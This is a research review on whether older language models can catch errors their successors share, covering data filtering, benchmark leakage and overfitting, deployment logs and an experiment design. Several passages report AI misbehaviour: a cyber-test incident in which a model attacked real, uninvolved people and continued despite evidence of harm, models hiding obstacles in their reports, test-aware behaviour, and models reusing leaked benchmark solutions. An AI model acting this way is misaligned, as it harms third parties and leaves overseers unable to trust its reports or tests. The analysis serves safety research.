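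A gap left by filtering may not shrink as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams, but were not noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model did, and the filtered models' disadvantage grew with size.

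The filtered models could still recognise medical text, though they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. After further training, the version without medical words learned to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. A developer might therefore be able to train a newer model to pass such questions to an older model that had read the missing text.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of biology question. An older model's advantage may therefore disappear if the newer one can look things up.

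### Filters that stay the same and filters that tighten

These experiments suggest that whether successive generations share failures depends partly on whether the developer changes the filter. If the filter stays the same, both models will lack the same text and tend to fail on the same questions. If the developer tightens it, the newer model will lack text that the older one was trained on. This is the clearest reason to expect an older model to catch something that a newer one misses.

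Suppose 50 test questions depend on text that a filter removes. Models that never saw the text fail on 80% of these questions, models that saw it fail on 30%, and their errors are otherwise independent. A newer model that never saw the text gets 40 questions wrong. An older model trained with the same filter would answer 8 of those 40 correctly, while one trained with a looser filter that kept the text would answer 28 correctly.

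Small changes to a filter can remove a great deal of text. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), raising the cut-off on the FineWeb-Edu scale from 2 to the usual 3 reduces the text kept by about three-quarters, from 5.4 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. This kind of change does happen between model generations, as when SK Telecom tightened its filter between A.X K1 and A.X K2.

The best evidence on tightening filters comes from an older study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. For one series, they applied the same quality classifier to C4, a large set of web text, with increasingly strict cut-offs. The table compares each model's question-answering results with those of a model trained on all of C4.

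| Share of text kept | All questions | Questions about books | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% | +6.1% |
| 84% | +1.0% | −4.0% | +3.7% |
| 73% | +1.2% | −3.5% | +1.8% |
| 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% | +1.7% |

Every filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on average but worse on questions about books, where the strictest filter caused the largest drop. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance in training, but the decline on books appears at all four cut-offs.

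The more offensive text Longpre and colleagues filtered out, the worse their models became at recognising it, even after training on examples. An older model with a looser filter might therefore be better for moderating online comments.

The same study also shows why the predictions could fail. Longpre and colleagues found that removing academic papers from another training set didn't lower results on academic questions, but removing its Common Crawl pages lowered them by 5.9%. The web pages probably covered much of the same material as the papers. A stricter filter creates a gap only if the discarded pages contained material missing from the rest, and the older model helps only if it was capable enough to learn that material.

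No published study appears to have tested either prediction by comparing the errors of differently filtered models question by question. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes suitable models but reports only their total scores. Its 3.4-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% on easy science questions after training on FineWeb-Edu, and 70.2% after training on DCLM, a web collection with a different filter. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, some trained on much more loosely filtered data than others, so researchers could test the second prediction without training new models.

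### Text from other years

Even if the filter stays the same, a newer model trains on different text because the web has changed. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The models did best on test data from around the time their training text ended, and the 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on data from the Obama years.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern with 411-million-parameter models, each trained on pages from a single year. But models trained on earlier pages had more trouble with later text than models trained on later pages had with earlier text. An older model may therefore have a small advantage on old material and a larger disadvantage on new material. Developers usually train on many years of pages together, which should reduce the older model's advantage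 further.

### Text that earlier models wrote

Newer training data also contain more text written by language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for errors by AI-text detectors, it estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from close to zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

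The share of AI text in training data could be lower or higher than 24%. AI text is less common on the best-connected websites (11.6% of pages) and on .edu and .gov sites, which an educational filter might favour. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment shows that a language model can raise a page's score just by rewriting it. Filtering doesn't keep all AI text out. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector on FineWeb-Edu and on Nemotron-CC, a training set from NVIDIA, and its estimates of AI text rose sharply in both after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

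A mistake that older models often make could therefore reach a newer model through the web, even if its developer never uses a teacher model. The newer model would then tend to give the same wrong answer as the older ones. How often this happens is unknown. Visokay and colleagues counted pages rather than errors, and included pages that a person wrote and AI only edited. Model collapse is a separate concern, and it is less likely while developers keep their older data.

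A model trained only on text from before 2022 would avoid nearly all of this influence. But it would probably be much less accurate than current models, which could make it a poor checker.

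## Benchmark optimisation: how shared tests shape what is left unfixed

Penedo and colleagues used benchmark scores to choose the filtering cut-off for the FineWeb-Edu dataset, so a benchmark can shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data. If developers use mostly the same benchmarks for every generation, each new model will improve most on what those benchmarks measure, and other kinds of failure may remain.

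### How a test influences a model

The mildest influence is selection, in which developers compare data mixes, settings and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and keep those that score best. They may also write training tasks with the same topics and answer format as the test, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls *benchmaxxing*. In reinforcement learning, the program that computes the reward often works like a benchmark's grader, for instance by running a few tests on the model's code. Test questions can also end up in the training data, because filters don't catch every copy.

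*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) likewise separates leaked questions from excessive training on the tested tasks. Rewording a question can reveal that a model's score is inflated because it memorised the original, but a model trained on thousands of similar questions may answer the new version correctly too.

### Errors outside the tests

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, of which 800 are of kinds that benchmarks cover. The first model gets 200 of these 800 wrong, and each new generation halves that number, with errors that are independent of those of other generations. All generations fail on the same 100 of the other 200 questions.

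| Generation | Errors on covered kinds | Errors on other kinds | Predecessor's coverage, covered kinds only | Predecessor's coverage, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 88% | 29% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 94% | 19% |

The first two generations have overall accuracies of 70% and 80%, the same as the older and newer models in the original table of 1,000 questions. By the fourth generation, the benchmark score is 97%, but overall accuracy is 87.5%, and 80% of the remaining errors are of kinds that no benchmark covers.

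The two coverage columns show that coverage rises on benchmark questions but halves across all questions. The rise occurs because each predecessor is more accurate on benchmark questions than the one before, so it is right on more of its successor's errors. A developer who measured coverage only on benchmarks would wrongly conclude that predecessors were becoming better at checking their successors.

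The example doesn't require anyone to cheat, but it assumes that progress on tested questions never helps with untested ones. In practice, some of it probably helps. The same trend still appears, though more slowly, as long as errors on untested questions shrink less quickly than errors on tested ones.

### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

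To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, though the margins of error were about 20 points either way. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops Aya and competes on the leaderboard.

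Publishing only the higher score from two identical copies of a model inflates the score without changing the model's errors. When a developer instead tests different versions and picks the one with the highest score, it favours whatever the voters like. If it chooses this way for every generation, its models may all keep the faults that voters seldom notice.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks, which roughly matches the assumption in the four-generation example.

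Older research suggests that selection alone does limited harm. Suppose a developer has 27 models that would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 1,000 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the luckiest model will score about 82.5%. If all 27 answer the same questions correctly, their scores will be identical, so choosing the highest gains nothing.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) developed this argument using 66 models for ImageNet, an image recognition test. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers proved that similarity between models reduces the risk of a misleadingly high score. Once they accounted for similarity, they calculated that developers could test about four times as many models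 on ImageNet with the same statistical guarantee.

If k models are chosen in advance and tested on n questions, their scores should differ from their true accuracy by no more than roughly √(log k ÷ n). If each new model depends on earlier results, as in real development, the difference could reach roughly √(k ÷ n) in the worst case. With 1,000 models and 50,000 questions, these limits are about 1 and 14 percentage points. The worst case doesn't seem to have happened. Mania and colleagues cite work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image test. Scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. Yadav and Bottou found no overfitting on a new test of handwritten digits.

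The same correlation that makes an older model a poor checker therefore keeps a test useful for longer. This probably applies to language models too, since their errors also overlap heavily. But many of their tests are small. On a 30-problem test, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will often score seven points too high or too low. More importantly, the argument covers only the selection of models by score, whereas language models may also have trained on the questions. Nor does it cover kinds of question outside the test. In the four-generation example, the untested errors remain even though every benchmark score is perfectly accurate.

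### New versions of old questions

Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a test's questions by writing new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Other people could barely tell the two sets apart, and in 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

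Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it in nearly every release and size, so new releases didn't remove the problem. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models may also have seen the old problems, but reasoned well enough to solve new ones. Phi-2 still solved over half of the new problems, so even the affected models hadn't merely memorised answers.

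*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025), a small follow-up, found that two models with about 7 billion parameters each lost accuracy when science questions were paraphrased. One of the two models also wrote the paraphrases, so some of the loss could be due to changes in the questions' meaning.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for much stronger models. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote a template, along with one program to generate new values for it and another to compute the answer. The answer program first had to reproduce the original problem's answer. Experts then checked and accepted all 220 new competition problems.

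Across 16 models, average accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. The drop for AIME 2025, which had been public for less time, was half as large. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, which is widely available but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. Cheng and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the original problems caused the drop.

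That is the most likely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 14-point drop is about four problems. If a few of the new versions happened to be harder, every model's score would have fallen, and the paper's confidence intervals don't account for this because they reflect variation between models, not between problems. Beyond-AIME is a useful control because the same method produced no drop there, though 11 of its 100 new versions only restated the original.

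Familiar questions can also hide shared errors. If an older and a newer model both remember the solution to a problem, the test records two correct answers, but a new version of the problem may show that neither can solve problems of that kind. In two of the paper's examples, models that had solved the original problem failed on the new version because they reused a step that no longer applied.

### When the test is in the training data

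*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides the clearest comparison of a model with its predecessor. It tested Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks with hidden grading rules. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on nine and K3 on one. When asked to list their instructions for 66 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on 34 and K3 on six.

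When asked for a four-part choral harmony, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests required. The example is weak on its own because a musician might guess such ranges, and an automatic judge made the counts. The large difference between K3.1 Pro and K3 is harder to explain away. Schaeffer and Räuker also found in an earlier report that K3.1 Pro kept applying a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict it. K3 seldom showed any knowledge of these rules, so it might catch this kind of mistake.

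Changing familiar coding tasks also lowered scores. On 89 tasks with new requirements or starting code, K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may simply have made the tasks harder.

The same study looked for leaked questions in four base models, which have had no post-training. Given a few test questions, Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash wrote out others that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval, including the reference solutions, and 80% of GSM8K. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four. ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway, so the adjustment doesn't show that the ranking would change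 on a new test.

ERNIE copied a spelling mistake from the HumanEval benchmark, which suggests that a model can learn a test's errors along with its answers. If two generations memorise the same wrong answer from a benchmark's answer key, both will give that answer and the benchmark will mark both correct.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, with hidden tests to decide whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it because of leaks and faulty grading. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details, such as a particular function name, that the problem description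 never mentioned.

About 82 of the test's problems are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Most of the failures that leading models still shared could therefore have come from flaws in the test.

Some models had also seen the solutions. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it had apparently learned from the software's release notes. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

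OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the top score came from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so limited that an incomplete fix can pass. Copying may also have raised scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

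### Scoring rules that reward mistakes

Even a test with sound questions can encourage errors through its scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour models that guess.

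The paper traces the guesses to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but that would lower its score on most benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model with 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points if it answers, and should decline. The argument shows what scoring encourages, but doesn't measure how many false statements scoring causes.

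Guesses of this kind may be among the easier shared errors to detect because the wrong answers vary. In the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, and three companies' chatbots gave three different wrong titles for his dissertation. An older model might not know the answer either, but it would probably guess differently.

A faulty reward could do more lasting damage. Random grading mistakes tend to average out, but if a set of code tests accepts a certain wrong program, the model earns the reward every time it writes that program. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such faults teach a model bad habits. Zhang trained a small Qwen2.5 coding model on 250 programming tasks, with rewards from either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 stricter ones. Each version was trained five times,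 for 400 steps each time.

The original tests gave rewards that were 8.4 percentage points too high by the stricter standard. Of the 2,821 programs that passed only the original tests, about 48% were definitely wrong. Yet the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.2 points better on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. Wrongly rewarded programs didn't become more common during training, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before training.

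In this experiment, the faulty tests rewarded mistakes the model already made rather than creating a new habit. Rewarding those mistakes could help them survive from one generation to the next. But the stricter tests hardly helped, and Zhang limits the conclusion to short training of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hidden rules look more like a grader's requirements that became a habit, though they could have come from leaked tests rather than rewards.

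### A failure that standard tests rarely cover

Most benchmark questions have an answer, and the numbers in them usually matter. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that don't fit this pattern. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. The paper calls this *salience bias*, because a prominent detail draws attention away from a basic requirement.

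The test has 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and the questions include irrelevant prices, times and distances. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models failed more often on questions with more irrelevant numbers.

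All 12 models failed on 207 questions, or 18.1% of the total. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 16 such questions, given each model's failure rate. As in the leaderboard surveys, differences in difficulty could explain much of the excess. The researchers had also kept questions because at least one of four strong models, all among the 12, failed them. The failure rates are therefore much higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

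To compare pairs of models, Wu and colleagues divided the number of questions that both failed by the number that at least one failed. Weaker models overlapped most, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash at 0.85. Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped least with the others, and the researchers conclude that it has the most distinctive failures. But this measure also falls when one model simply fails less often. The published figures for its five least similar partners can be converted into coverage:

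| Other model | Right on Opus 4.7's failures | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 24% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 8% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4% | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3% | 9% |

The model that differed most correctly answered many questions that the other five got wrong. When it was wrong, the others were seldom right, so none of them would have been much use for correcting its mistakes.

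Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT improved from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, while the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.8%. The selection of questions can't explain that decline, because R1 was one of the four models used to find difficult questions and V4 Pro was not.

The failures don't seem to come mainly from missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues retested four of the models on cases where they had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway. When asked only about the underlying fact, all four answered correctly more than 90% of the time. In a separate test with two models, telling them to check first whether the plan was possible also raised scores substantially. An older model given the whole request may make the same mistake as its successor, but it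 might catch the mistake if the developer asks it only whether the plan can work.

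## Records from deployed models: failures that persist, vanish or appear

Records from deployed models show what people ask, including questions that researchers didn't think to put in benchmarks, so they may reveal failures that no benchmark covers. But the records rarely include correct answers to check the model's responses against, and a model's instructions and users often change when the model does.

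### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. This public collection comes from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for letting others publish their conversations. A failure is *visible* if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the model, and *invisible* otherwise. The study found failures in 63% of conversations. In 79% of those, all the failures were invisible, so a company that looked only for complaints would miss most of the conversations with failures.

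Newer models did the labelling in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 marked which of 63 signals each conversation contained, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure. When GPT-5.4 judged the same reports for a sample of 10,000 conversations, it agreed with Opus on 94% of verdicts. When both models worked from the conversations instead, they agreed on 86%. The higher agreement doesn't prove that the reports made the verdicts more accurate, because two models reading the same report can both repeat its mistakes.

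To find out whether newer models fail in the same ways, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent only one message, and had four newer models answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. The 41.7% is hard to reconcile with the full sample's failure rate of 63%. Single-message conversations also happened to make up 63% of the full sample, so about 98% of the longer conversations would have to have failed for both rates to be right. The smaller sample or its labels may therefore be unusual.

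Most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The simulation almost guarantees this, because a failure becomes visible when the user responds to the answer, and a simulated conversation ends with the answer. In real conversations with more than one user message, only about half of the failures were invisible.

Some signals became more common in the newer answers. The table compares the original answers with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows how much the annotator models agreed on each signal, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

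| Signal | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.42 |
| Conversation stalled | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.47 |
| Answered without asking for clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% | 0.21 |
| Gave more than the user wanted | 17.2% | 27.9% | 0.10 |
| Malfunctioned | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.78 |

The largest increase is in a signal on which the annotators hardly agreed. The rise in malfunctions is more credible, though it amounts to only 39 extra cases. Potts and Sudhof suggest that people may now expect more of AI, but that can't explain a rise found in answers to the same old messages.

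The choice of annotator could also exaggerate the improvement. Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same developer. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the labelling may work well partly because the annotators are much more capable than the models in WildChat. The annotators lose this advantage when they judge models of their own generation.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one checker detected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If Opus had the same detection rates and raised no false alarms, the true failure rates would be about 61% for the original answers and 59% for newer models with a measured rate of 10%. This is an extreme case, because the checker in those tests was judging solutions to mathematics problems and was older than the stronger model. Some of the improvement is surely real, but nobody can say how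 much until people check a sample of the newer answers that Opus accepted.

Both generations answered the same messages, so the study's data could also be used to measure coverage, but the paper reports only totals. If the failures were independent, the older models would have succeeded on about 58% of the messages that a newer model failed.

### Behaviour audits across releases

Other audits measure how a model behaves rather than whether its answers are correct. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on tendencies such as *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy). Each question was a short passage with a blank and five options for filling it, each scored from 1 to 5. On most scales, a higher score meant worse behavior.

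| Upgrade | Scales on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini → Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

The newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. But for smaller updates, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, it scored lower in 12 of 22. One of these updates wasn't really an update, since it compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the larger Opus 4.6.

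Bosnjakovic calculates that 26 improvements in 30 comparisons would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but each pair of models accounts for up to eight of them, and several scales measure related forms of sycophancy. Counting each upgrade once gives four improvements out of four, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

The list of upgrades also leaves out Meta. Llama 4 Scout scored worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B on all four scales for which the paper gives individual scores, though the models also differ in size. The changes can also be small. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by between 0.04 and 0.22 points on the same four scales.

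Differences between developers were more consistent. Anthropic ranked first or second on 13 of 14 scales, and even its oldest model deferred less to authority than the newest models from most other developers. Meta ranked last on ten scales, partly because of one small model. These patterns suggest that some tendencies persist from one generation to the next.

Most of the evidence on more recent models comes from developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

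According to OpenAI, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. A failure can therefore become rarer in deployment without any change to the model. Someone comparing usage records from before and after an upgrade could easily credit the new model with an improvement that came from new instructions, or blame it for a failure that the old instructions had prevented.

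OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. This is a large sample of realistic work, but the ratio doesn't show whether Astra was flagged on tasks that Sol had handled properly.

### Replaying an incident with other models

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported the results of a follow-up investigation.

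The full report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team replayed the incident with several models and built 100 similar scenarios, all simulated so that no model could harm anyone. The table shows how often each model took an attack on an outsider to its final stage in the 100 scenarios.

| Anthropic model | Rate | OpenAI model | Rate |
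|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

The rate rose and then fell among Anthropic's models, while among OpenAI's it rose with each release. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the models mostly cited practical obstacles in their written reasoning, not harm or the limits of the task. A more capable successor may overcome those obstacles, so a failure can first appear in a later model's records even if earlier models had the same tendency.

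Järviniemi and colleagues don't attribute the fall among newer Claude models to better alignment alone, since those models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

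Anthropic's measurements suggest that models' awareness of being tested is still increasing. During audits, the company examines models' internal activity and estimates how often a sense of being tested shaped a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar finding from OpenAI, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test.

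The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in the institute's scenarios is compatible with OpenAI's finding that Astra received half as many flags, because OpenAI used coding tasks and the institute used hacking challenges. In 89% of the institute's runs, Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol, so it may have behaved differently than it would on a real network. Neither study gives an overall rate of misbehaviour.

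The replay bears more directly on checking. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. The model continued the attack in every run, yet when asked separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models tested showed the same inconsistency. With a simpler question, whether the person was real, the gap was clear for only three of the seven models.

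As with the car wash question, asking a checker directly about a proposed action might therefore catch a failure that the acting model doesn't avoid, even if both are the same model. Showing the checker the acting model's reasoning could remove this advantage. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

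### Developers who go back to an older model

Some programmers have returned to older models after an upgrade. Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs described one reason in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. Twiss gave several models a program that referred to a column missing from its data and asked them to fix the error. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a good answer would point out that the column was missing.

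*GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (AI Frontier, 2026) reports that GPT-4 gave a good answer in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 produced a plausible but wrong fix every time. *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (hapticpaper, 2026) describes the concern as a shift from obvious crashes to code that runs but is subtly wrong.

The difference between ten successes and none is far too large to be luck, but ten trials of one task show only that this task got worse. In Cacioli's study, 12.7% of questions got reliably worse between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. At that rate, someone who tried ten unrelated questions would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one that had got worse, and would probably write about that one.

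Twiss suggests that developers trained newer models on whether users accepted the code, which would reward fixes that merely seem to work, but the test can't confirm this. GPT-6.2's failure to mention obstacles looks related, but without the same test on all the models in between, nobody can tell whether the failure persisted or disappeared and came back.

Tao of Mac's *Notes on GPT 5.x Model Regressions* describes how GPT-5.5 kept making unrelated changes to a developer's code. He therefore gave it and the older GPT-5.3-Codex identical copies of the program and the same request to find and fix faults. In all five paired runs, he judged the older model's fixes more complete and its tests more reliable. He now uses GPT-5.3-Codex to audit the code and newer models for planning and conversation.

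Both models had the same instructions and tools, which makes this better evidence than a general impression that quality has declined. If the models were equally good, a model named in advance would have a one in 32 chance of winning all five comparisons. However, the developer knew which model had produced each result, already suspected GPT-5.5, and tested only one program. He calls the evidence anecdotal. GPT-5.3-Codex is also a specialised coding model, so it may have won for that reason rather than because GPT-5.5 had lost some ability.

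The report omits how many faults the program contained, how many each model found, and how many of the older model's changes were unnecessary, so nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The developer also didn't have GPT-5.5 audit code written by GPT-5.3-Codex, which might have exposed just as many faults. Reports like this can't show how common such declines are, because developers who upgrade and notice no decline seldom write about it.

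## Experiments that would show whether older models catch what newer ones miss

Programmers' own reports leave out detection and false alarm rates. An experiment could measure both, because researchers can choose the questions and the checkers to compare before seeing any results. No published study appears to have done this for a model and its direct successor.

### A checking experiment, step by step

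1. Write new questions after both models' training data end. A program, or two experts working separately, must be able to verify the answers.
2. Ask the newer model each question at least three times and grade its answers.
3. Have the older model check those answers in two ways. It first solves the problem without seeing the newer model's solution, and then judges that solution in a fresh session.
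4. Have several control models check the same answers with the same instructions, tools and budget.
5. Report each checker's detection rate, its false alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags) and the resulting change in accuracy.

The questions should be new, but not about recent events that neither model could know about. Mathematics problems, small programs with thorough tests and questions about a supplied document are all suitable. Researchers should also set the instructions and scoring rules in advance and keep every raw answer, as Ku and Siddiqui (2026) recommend in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*.

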